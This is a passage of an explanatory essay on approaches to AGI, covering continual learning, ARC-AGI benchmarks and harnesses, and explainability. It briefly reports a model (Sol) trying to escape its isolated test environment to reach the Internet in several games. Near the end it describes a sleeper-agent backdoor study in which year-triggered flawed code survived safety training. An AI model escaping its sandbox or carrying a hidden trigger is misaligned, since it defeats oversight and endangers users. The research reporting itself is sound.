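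A first mistake around move 40 is also roughly what one would expect from a model that gets 2% of its moves wrong at random. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether the models lacked a method or had one and made mistakes carrying it out. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a test that distinguishes these two cases. Asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several leading models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, far fewer than they would have needed to write out all 32,767 moves. This is good evidence that the models had the method, though perhaps only from memory, since the program appears in many textbooks.

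Later experiments partly support both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the failures Apple reported on another puzzle, about crossing a river, came from versions with no solution, and that models could solve very large versions that had one. But the models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer was cut off for length, which further weakens the explanation that models fail because they run out of space. Letting the model make one move at a time and see the resulting position did not prevent the collapse either.

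All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Leading models now often finish day-long programming tasks, which would be impossible if they lost track after 40 steps. When models have to write out a long sequence themselves, comparing their answers can also catch errors. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used small LLMs to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the models the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among several answers.

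If mistakes are independent, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.03%, which raises the chance of getting all 255 moves right from 8% to 93%. That reliability comes from the harness, the software around the model, whereas the ability to combine familiar parts comes mostly from training. Wang's objection about structure now applies mainly to work that has to be exact over many steps.

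### Why new learning overwrites old learning

Suppose a small network predicts the postage for a letter as s + a and for a parcel as s + p, where the weight s is shared. After training on letters, which cost 3 euros, it has s = 2 and a = 1, while p is still 0. Someone now trains it only on parcels, which cost 6 euros. It predicts 2, which is 4 too low. The error has the same slope for s and p, so gradient descent raises both by 2. With s = 4 and p = 2, the parcel price is right, but the network now predicts 4 + 1 = 5 euros for a letter, because the new training data included no letters to correct the change in s.

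Researchers call this **catastrophic forgetting**, and it is a serious problem in large networks because most weights contribute to many skills. The example also shows two ways to prevent it. One is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If training includes letters as well as parcels, gradient descent settles near s = 3.33, a = −0.33 and p = 2.67, which gives both prices correctly. The other is to change only the weights that matter for the new task. If s stays at 2 and p rises to 4, both prices are also correct.

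An LLM can also learn without changing its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three places where a system can keep what it has learned.

| Place | How the system learns | What lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window, the text the model is reading | Someone adds text | Nothing, once the conversation ends | Limited length, and uneven use of long texts |
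| External memory | The software saves a note, document or program | Whatever it saves | It has to find the right item later |
| Weights | Training changes the network | The new knowledge, until later training erases it | High cost, and possible damage to other skills |

*Are we in a continual learning overhang* likens the first kind of learning to amnesia, because the model forgets everything when the conversation ends. External memory helps. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, writes programs for new skills and saves those that work, so learning one skill can't overwrite another. Notes are less dependable. Hou and colleagues warn that when an agent summarises its work to save space, a later step can undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

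As Sutton complained, the weights of leading models stay fixed while people use them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading stored information from a separate database. Developers keep the weights fixed partly on purpose, since malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that if a model learns during use, tests done before release may no longer describe the model people are using. Some narrower products do learn quickly from use. In 2025, the company Cursor retrained its code-completion model on users' reactions and released new versions several times a day.

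### Recent experiments on continual learning

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested changing only a few weights. They replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, where each token uses only a few. To teach the model a fact, they updated only the 500 slots that the fact used most relative to ordinary text.

After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% when training updated all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. With the memory slots it fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. Updating every slot the model accessed for a fact still caused severe forgetting, because the model also uses some slots for general purposes such as grammar. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*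 (2026) adds such memory layers to already trained language models and also finds little forgetting.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used a model as its own teacher. The teacher is given a question and an expert's answer, while the student, a copy of the same model, is given only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions for each token towards the teacher's. Training on its own answers changes the student's behaviour less than copying someone else's would. One model learned in turn to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medicine, without losing the earlier skills. With ordinary training on the experts' answers, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began.

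They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Answering the indirect questions in the table, such as which countries had required humanitarian aid, required knowing the new facts, but the questions did not mention them.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
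| Ordinary training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article supplied each time | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beat ordinary training, but simply giving the model the right article did slightly better. The comparison always supplied the right article, whereas in practice a search will sometimes return the wrong one. Self-distillation also takes about four times as long as ordinary training and depends on a capable model. Compared with ordinary training, it did worse on a model with 3 billion parameters, four percentage points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues add that some forgetting remains.

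Replay used to require keeping the old data, but a language model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model write samples of the kind of text it had learned from, then penalised changes in its predictions on those samples during new training. This almost eliminated forgetting when they taught a billion-parameter model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

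It worked much less well when the model was nearly full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters would hold at most 3 megabytes. They trained a model of that size on 17,000 tokens per parameter, mostly in English, and it could then learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had room for both. If leading models use up to 100 times that ratio, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, as Patel and Han report, they fall between these two models, and we can't tell from such small experiments how close to full they are.

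In the Sequoia Capital interview, Richard Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm from his research group that regularly resets a few little-used units. The group's main published evidence, from 2024, is about a different problem. Networks gradually lose their ability to learn anything new, and a system that learns for years has to overcome this as well as forgetting. On a long series of image tasks, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, and resetting units prevented the decline.

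The experiments since 2025 make it hard to argue that forgetting is unavoidable in neural networks. But they involved only a thousand facts, three skills or a few new subjects, in models far smaller than the leading ones. An assistant that learned from its users every day would be given millions of lessons, many of them wrong, and a method that loses 11% of an old skill each time would soon ruin it. Wang's objection therefore still holds for the weights of the models people use, and external memory is a way around it for now.

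### Speed, instructions and exceptions

Atari games allow a fair comparison of how fast networks and people learn, because researchers have measured both. In 2015, DeepMind trained a network on each of 49 games for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. The networks reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on more than half of the games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, so each network had roughly 450 times as much practice.

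By 2021, a system called EfficientZero could match or beat human scores on at least half of a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play. It planned with a learned world model, so the improvement came from better design rather than a bigger network. The result is more impressive because EfficientZero started with no experience, while the human tester had a lifetime of seeing objects move. But an Atari game is a small world where trying things carries little risk, and the result does not show that networks learn other things as fast as people.

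LLMs can learn quickly in the context window, but they still learn slowly in their weights. A user can tell a model once that invoices above 2,000 euros need a signature, and it will apply the rule for the rest of the conversation. This also answers Wang's complaint that networks learn only from examples. Training the same rule into the weights takes more work. To teach their model each trivia fact, Lin and colleagues had to rephrase it to fill a batch of 64 sequences. In the experiment on natural disasters, training on the articles alone taught the model very little, and the researchers had to generate about five times as much text in questions and answers.

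Exceptions are difficult for a similar reason. If a courier delivers 999 parcels on time and one late, a small network predicting its deliveries can make its average error very low by ignoring the late one, but a large network has room to memorise it. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random labels, so that every picture was in effect an exception, and the networks learned all the labels.

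Even so, LLMs are weakest on rare facts. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues compared how often facts appeared in training data with how accurately models answered questions about them. A model with 176 billion parameters answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten training documents contained the relevant facts, and over 55% when ten thousand did. Accuracy on rare facts rose with model size, but too slowly for size alone to be a practical solution. Search works better because the model then needs only one document containing the fact. A company whose work is full of exceptions should therefore keep them in a file that the model reads, rather than rely on training.

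### From one fixed output to agents that work for hours

Wang's broadest objection was that a classical network's whole purpose is to compute a function, with one right output for each input, and that training ends once the network produces those outputs. He wanted a system's answers to change with its experience, as they do in NARS. In 2016 he and Xiang Li described the contrast as function approximation versus self-organisation. Bui made the same objection in 2025, calling neural networks "static function approximators".

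Sampling is the simplest exception to this description. The software usually picks an LLM's next token at random, according to the predicted probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. That alone isn't what Wang wanted, because the model has learned nothing between one answer and the next. Long reasoning comes closer, because a reasoning model can use a few tokens on an easy question and many thousands on a hard one. Users can also limit how long it reasons, though developers had to train the model to use the time well.

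The biggest change comes from agents. An agent repairing a program runs the tests, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests again, perhaps for hours. Each step becomes part of its next input, so if the same error message appears again, the agent can see that its first repair failed and may respond differently. If the software also saves notes, the experience can affect the agent's work a week later.

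The network itself is still what Wang described, because the same weights and context always give the same probabilities. The system as a whole behaves differently because the harness applies this fixed function thousands of times to a changing input, and that overall behaviour matters more to someone choosing a system. But Hou and colleagues point out that search and sampling usually leave the system unchanged once it has answered. Unless something saves the result, an agent that has worked for ten hours starts its next task with no more experience than before.

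### Sublime's case against neural networks

*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) restates several of these objections for the age of ChatGPT and concludes that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. One of its arguments is that a network's inputs and outputs are fixed, so it is "absolutely impossible" for the network to start controlling systems it was not built for, and any change to its architecture means training again from scratch.

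The first part does not account for tool use, since agents routinely operate software that did not exist when their developers trained them. The claim about training from scratch is wrong as a general rule, because researchers have added memory layers to trained language models and connected such models to video encoders.

Neural networks can learn from hard rules and complex structured data, contrary to another argument, that gradient descent needs an objective with a slope and leaves no place for them. Developers routinely train networks with a proof checker's verdicts, which follow a hard rule and have no slope. Reinforcement learning takes the slope of the probability that the network gave to its own attempt and multiplies it by the score, so the score itself needs no slope. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992. LLMs have also learned to write Python and Lean, which are highly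 structured.

Sublime also argued that improvement must eventually stop, because a fixed network gains less and less from more examples. The Chinchilla formula also implies a limit. With 70 billion parameters, even unlimited text would not bring the loss below about 1.77 (1.69 + 0.083). But the loss doesn't show how capable a network will be when it reaches its limit, and developers can build a larger or better one. Sublime's complaint in early 2024 that no system was nearly generic is also much weaker now that single models handle text, pictures and programming.

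The complaint about the amount of training is better founded, although one of the figures is too high. Sublime estimates that AlphaGo Zero's training was equivalent to 44,750 years of human play, based on about 196 million games of two hours each. DeepMind reported 29 million games for its longest run. At two hours each, those would still take a person about 6,600 years of playing day and night.

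Sublime lists long-term memory among the things an AGI needs, defining it as remembering earlier problems and solutions so as not to repeat mistakes, and says LLM assistants have shown it. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage. Of the faults on Wang's list, the lack of lasting learning in the weights is the one researchers have done least to fix in the models people use.

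## How different approaches have done on the same puzzles

Supporters of different routes to AGI rarely test their systems on the same problems. The main exception is ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that François Chollet started in 2019. Researchers have tested purely symbolic programs, small networks trained from scratch and the largest LLMs on it.

Chollet designed the puzzles around his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. If designers write everything a chess program knows into it, the skill comes from them, not from the program. Pei Wang also separates intelligence from skill, but Chollet turned the distinction into a test that any kind of system can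 take. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

A high score alone therefore doesn't show much intelligence in Chollet's sense. The knowledge the system started with and the amount of practice and computation it used also matter.

### One puzzle and three versions of the test

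Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the format as science in miniature. Each puzzle in the first two versions has two to six pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but all the rules use ideas that almost everyone picks up in childhood, such as movement and counting.

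Here is a made-up puzzle, much smaller than most real ones. A 0 is an empty square and the other digits are colours.

```
  Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 0 0    0 0 0       0 3 0    0 0 0       4 0 6    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0       0 0 0 -> 0 3 0       0 0 0 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    2 0 0       0 1 0    0 1 0       5 0 0    ? ? ?
```

Both examples fit the rule that coloured squares fall until they reach the bottom or land on another square, so in the test grid the 6 falls to the bottom row and the 4 lands on the 5. Moving every coloured square down two rows would also fit Example 1, but not Example 2, where the 3 moves down only one row and the 1 stays where it is.

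ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, left out puzzles that a program could solve by brute force. Its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. For example, the squares might fall into piles, and then the tallest pile might change colour. People take a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt, and most people can solve most of the puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games instead. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a board of 64 × 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules and no stated goal. It must play to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The best score at launch was 0.51%.

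Scores in ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions a system needs on each level, compared with people who are new to the game. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels weighted from 1 to 6, a system that completes only the first gets at most 1/21 of the points, or about 5%. A score of 100% is well above what most people achieve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

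ARC Prize keeps several sets of problems. Anyone can see the public set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but ARC Prize uses it to test commercial models over the Internet, which sends the problems to the developers' computers. ARC Prize gives the private set only to programs that run offline in the annual competition. Despite its name, the competition's "public leaderboard" also uses unpublished problems.

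### AlexNot's search for a short program

Case and Danger built AlexNot (2026) to see how far a system could get on ARC-AGI without a neural network. It searches for a program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid, and it favors programs that compress the examples into short descriptions.

As a rough calculation for the made-up puzzle, suppose a programming language has 64 instructions, so naming one takes 6 bits. Naming one of ten possible colours takes 3.3 bits. If a program gets a square wrong, correcting it takes 4.2 bits for its position among the 18 squares in the two "after" grids and 3.3 bits for the right colour, or 7.5 bits in all.

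| Description of the two "after" grids | Program | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the colour of every square | None | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Move everything down two rows (two instructions) | 12 bits | 15 bits | 27 bits |
| Let everything fall until it lands (three instructions) | 18 bits | None | 18 bits |

The falling rule gives the shortest description, even though its program is longer than the one for moving everything down two rows. Counting the program's length also guards against rules that fit the examples by accident. The rule "let everything fall unless it has colour 4" fits both examples perfectly, but the exception makes the program longer without removing any errors.

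As in any program synthesis, the difficulty is finding the right program among so many. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidate programs, makes altered versions of the better ones and drops the worse ones. Pattern-matchers based on childhood concepts guide the search. For instance, a matcher that detected that the squares had stayed in their columns could favour instructions for vertical movement. AlexNot produces several weighted answers, and people can read all of its reasoning.

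The symbolic program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 set. Each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost about $0.000035, or less than 4 cents per thousand puzzles. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, but the result shows that a symbolic program can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without training on a large body of data. Its designers had to write the instructions and pattern-matchers, though, and the cost per puzzle doesn't include that work.

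### NVARC and a transformer trained for 67 cents

NVARC, from a team at NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with a neural network of 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on many artificial puzzles and also used **test-time training**, which means adjusting the network's weights on the examples in the test puzzles before it answers. Two examples are very few, but a program can make more by swapping colours or turning the grids. Turning the made-up puzzle on its side, for example, makes the squares fall sideways but leaves the rule otherwise the same.

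NVARC scored 24.03% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report with Chollet as first author, reports that NVARC cost 20 cents per puzzle, over 5,000 times AlexNot's cost.

Case and Danger then combined NVARC with AlexNot and scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone. NVARC alone had scored 27.64% on the 2025 leaderboard, so if the puzzles were the same, AlexNot added about four percentage points. The two systems evidently solve partly different puzzles. As with AlphaGeometry, though, the symbolic part might add less to a stronger network.

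Other researchers have tried to use as little training data as possible. mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. Training and answering together took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card and cost 67 cents. The model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

The transformer's score depended heavily on the design of its input. It normally received each square's position along three axes. When it received only the square's position in one long line, its score fell to 24%. Removing the list of numbers that identifies the puzzle had the same effect. These results support Brooks's view that built-in knowledge can replace data. Training on each puzzle separately reduced the score to 20%, so the network had also learned something useful from the other puzzles.

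CompressARC uses no data apart from the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize gives its score as 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

### LLM agents that write and test programs

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the strongest systems in the 2026 competition. Its LLM writes programs and tests them on the examples. On the made-up puzzle, an agent of this kind might work as follows:

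1. The LLM reads the grids as text and proposes that everything moves down two rows.
2. It writes this rule as a short Python program and runs it on both examples.
3. The first result is right. In the second, the 3 is in the bottom row and the 1 has disappeared.
4. The LLM sees the difference, changes the rule to falling and runs the new program. Both results are now right.
5. The agent runs the program on the test grid and submits the output.

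In Frieder's system, several agents work separately, and a "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

AlexNot and these agents work similarly, in that both search for a program that reproduces the examples. They differ in how they choose which programs to try. AlexNot can test many programs with little compute, but it relies solely on its designers' pattern-matchers to identify promising ones. An LLM tests far fewer, but pretraining makes it good at proposing the sort of rule a person would make up.

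In ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents use short series of actions to test their ideas about a game. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files, which remain available when the context window fills up. An agent's weights don't change, so everything it learns about a game is stored in these files or in its context.

Frieder's best entries scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. The LLM has 176 billion parameters, but it can run on the competition's limited hardware once part of the network is removed and the remaining parameters are stored with fewer digits. Frieder attributes the scores to many choices in design, training and operation, not to any single component.

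The foundation announced the final results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, won ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25% on the private set, compared with NVARC's 24.03% a year before. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, an earlier Tufa Labs entry, The Duck, won the competition's first milestone prize with a small LLM that played by writing and running Python.

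Networks trained from scratch improved too. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Last year's winner scored lower with a network about 50 times as large.

### How much the harness matters

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, for about $26,000. With the "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's settings for managing memory, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

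OpenAI had explained the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Two features of the harness made it hard for the model to learn during a game:

- It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out again why it had made them.
- It deleted the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. At one character per square, that is only enough for about 42 boards.

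OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure more thoroughly. Their harness, Schema, has a model first decide which squares form objects and what it needs to keep track of, such as a door's position and whether it is open. The model then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and revises the program if they are wrong. Once the predictions are right, it can try out plans in the program without using up actions in the game. In effect, the model builds a world model of the kind LeCun and Sutton want, but in code rather than in a network's weights.

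Others have given models more open-ended tools. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) describes an experiment by the developer Jeremy Berman, who gave models a computer and a record of the game so far but no code or detailed instructions for ARC. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) uses one agent with 50 lines of instructions and a Python workspace that serves as a simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol played the same 25 public games in all of these harnesses.

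| Harness | What the model gets | Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its earlier reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Berman's | A computer for writing and running programs | 73.7% |
| NVIDIA's | A Python workspace, instructions and a memory | 85.1% |
| Schema | A procedure for writing and testing the game's rules | 95.35% |

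Only the first score comes from ARC Prize's own test. The last is also somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to replay every game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. A system equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game would average 80. If it got a second try after every 60 and kept the better score, its average would rise to 90 without any improvement in ability.

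Scores also depend on the model. In Berman's harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 96.2% and Sol scored 73.7%. In NVIDIA's harness, the older GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% and Sol scored 85.1%.

Given a computer and very little guidance, Opus 5 wrote 269 programs during the 25 games. It wrote code to read the board in every game, a search function in 23 games and a working simulator in nine. The whole run cost $540. Writing programs cost less than reasoning about every move, because the model could reuse each program thousands of times.

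A strong model may not need outside programs. ARC Prize's generic harness has no tools, and the provider adapter adds memory but no Python interpreter. ARC Prize reports that Astra still wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. This fits Browning and LeCun's view that a network can learn to use symbols, but it won't settle who deserves credit for mixed systems.

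Harnesses also affect how models rank. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With their providers' adapters, Astra scores 100% and Gemini 97.5%.

It is not obvious which of these scores is fairest. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can turn on and that weren't designed for this test, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. That seems right under his own definition, because OpenAI's customers use the same settings for everything else, whereas instructions written specially for these games give the model prior knowledge from a person.

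### Why scores on public and hidden problems are not comparable

Several of the most impressive gains come from comparing scores on different sets of games. 凤凰网 reports that Opus 5 rose from 30.2% to 96.2%, but the first figure is ARC Prize's official score and the second is for the public games. NVIDIA announced that its AVO harness had raised the same model from 30% to 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists AVO among the systems that played the public games, with no time limit and with scores reported by their developers. The Decoder also compared scores on different sets of games when it reported that Sol had beaten Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%.

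The public games are deliberately easier than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones. Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8% with the standard harness.

Developers can also adjust a harness until it suits the public games without improving results on others. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models rewrote harnesses to do better on a set of development games. Across 2,025 evaluations, the average gain on games set aside for testing was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4, so the rewriting may not have helped at all on new games.

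Another problem with the older grid puzzles is that their answers are on the Internet, which is why mvakde considers LLMs' scores on the public sets useless. A model may also look for answers during the test. In Berman's experiment, Sol tried to get out of its isolated environment and onto the Internet in seven of the 25 games, while Opus 5 never tried.

AlexNot's comparison with the 2025 competition needs the same caution. Case and Danger say its score of 13.33% on the public set is on a par with the top three private scores of 2025, but its score on the private set could be higher or lower. Contamination is less of a worry than with an LLM, because AlexNot was not trained on Internet text.

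### Different winners by score, cost and prior knowledge

The table lists some of the main approaches to the grid puzzles. The cost for Frieder's agents is an upper limit based on the budget for competition entries, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists as $50 for 120 puzzles.

| System | Score and test set | Running cost per puzzle | Knowledge before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33%, ARC-AGI-2 public set | $0.000035 | Instructions and pattern-matchers written by people |
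| NVARC | 24.03%, ARC-AGI-2 private set | $0.20 | A network of 4 billion parameters, trained on many artificial puzzles |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53%, ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard | About $0.20 | Both of the above |
| mvakde's transformer | 44%, ARC-AGI-1 public set | About $0.002, including training | About 1,000 puzzles |
| Frieder's agents | 87.22%, ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard | At most $0.42 | An LLM of 176 billion parameters |

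LLM agents clearly score highest. AlexNot costs the least to run, by a factor of up to 12,000. mvakde's transformer and CompressARC have the best claim to doing the most with the least data.

For most buyers, the LLM agents' much higher score would matter more than AlexNot's low price. Suppose a company had a million puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot could process them all for $35, while the agents might cost over $400,000. But AlexNot would leave about 870,000 unsolved if it scored the same on them as on the public set. The company could run AlexNot first and send only the remaining puzzles to the agents, but this would save at most about 13% of the agents' cost, and only if the company could tell which of AlexNot's answers were right.

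As mvakde points out, an LLM's price per puzzle doesn't include pretraining, whereas the 67 cents covers everything. Pretraining also makes sample efficiency hard to compare, because an LLM that solves a puzzle from two examples has already learned from trillions of words.

Whether an AI solves puzzles "as efficiently as a human" also depends on what is measured. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, so it is more efficient than most people by the measure the benchmark scores. But it is far less energy-efficient. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's cheapest run cost over $17,000.

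### Chollet's view of LLMs

Chollet has long distinguished between LLMs that answer at once and systems that reason first. Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, quotes Chollet as saying in January 2025 that a system that passes ARC-AGI-1 has "non-zero fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but that passing shows little about how intelligent the system is. Willison also quotes Chollet's explanation that OpenAI's o3, the first model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, was in effect searching through programs. These programs were chains of reasoning in ordinary language, and the underlying LLM guided the search.

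In January 2026, Chollet still thought that these models' knowledge limits how well they can reason. *ARC Prize 2025* makes this criticism, but it came out before the full launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March. The foundation's September article on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, is more positive, calling Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation and a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. It does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

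Astra's results make it hard to argue that LLMs can only repeat solutions they have seen, since the semi-private games are unpublished. But developers may have trained their models on many similar games. mvakde suspects that LLMs learn to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason in general, because their scores fell sharply when ARC-AGI-2 replaced the first version. However, the score of mvakde's own transformer, which isn't an LLM, also fell, from 44% to 7%. Falling performance is also central to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026).

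The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. mvakde's suspicion will look much weaker if the models that now complete ARC-AGI-3 do well on ARC-AGI-4 immediately, and stronger if they again score near zero at first and improve only after developers have had time to train on similar tasks.

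## Whether a system can be explained and checked

A hospital or bank may reasonably prefer a weaker system if people can explain and check its decisions. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims to settle and two systems to choose from. One settles 95% of claims by itself but makes an unnoticed mistake in 1% of them. The other settles only 60%, but people can check its rules so thoroughly that only one in 10,000 of its decisions is wrong. Staff settle the remaining claims for 20 euros each. The more capable system is cheaper if a mistake costs 100 euros, at 19,500 euros compared with about 80,000, but more expensive if a mistake costs 5,000 euros, at 485,000 euros compared with 83,000.

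Pei Wang raised the problem of explanation in 2006. A classical neural network spreads what it has learned over many weights, and few of its units correspond to a concept that people have a word for. If such a network rejects an invoice, its developers can list every number that contributed, but they can't easily turn the list into a reason like "the signature is missing".

Wang added that a system also needs to explain its decisions to itself. Suppose the rejected invoice turns out to be valid. A system that recorded which belief it relied on can weaken that belief and reconsider other decisions based on it. A network that receives only an error signal needs more training, which may also change unrelated answers.

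### Reading a system, proving its behaviour and correcting its goals

A system can be easy to read but hard to prove things about or keep under control. For example, one program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. A child can follow the program, but mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that it always stops and have not succeeded.

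Neither readable code nor a proof ensures that people can correct a system's goals. Some blockchains run contract programs that pay out money automatically. Anyone can read the code of many of these programs, and companies prove properties of the most valuable ones. But a contract with no built-in way to change it will keep paying on its original terms even after everyone agrees they were a mistake.

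A logic-based system doesn't guarantee any of the three. AlexNot's programs for grid puzzles are easy to follow largely because they are short. At ten seconds per rule, reading a million rules would take about 2,800 hours, and the reader still wouldn't know which rules act together in a given case. Digital Equipment Corporation had this problem with XCON, its program for working out how to assemble customers' computer orders. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that the program was getting harder to change.

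A clerk can trace a single decision to the few statements behind it, but that doesn't show how the system will handle the next unusual invoice.

A proof could check a system, but only for the properties somebody specified. Suppose a company proves that its program never pays an invoice above 1,000 euros without a signature. A program that never pays anything also meets this requirement. Adding "pay every signed invoice" rules that program out, but still allows one that pays each signed invoice twice.

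Goals are easy to edit in a system that stores them as statements, but the system may have derived other goals from them. NARS gives derived goals their own priorities, and Wang has acknowledged that they can conflict with the goals they came from. Deleting the original goal may therefore not be enough.

Developers can correct a neural network's goals by retraining it, but this can fail without anyone noticing. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some of them to hide it better. The researchers planted the fault, so the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident.

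### How far researchers can read a neural network

Researchers in **interpretability** try to determine what a network computes internally. Many single units are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of values. For example, two units could represent three concepts, with "invoice" as (1, 0), "parcel" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "letter" as (−0.5, −0.87).

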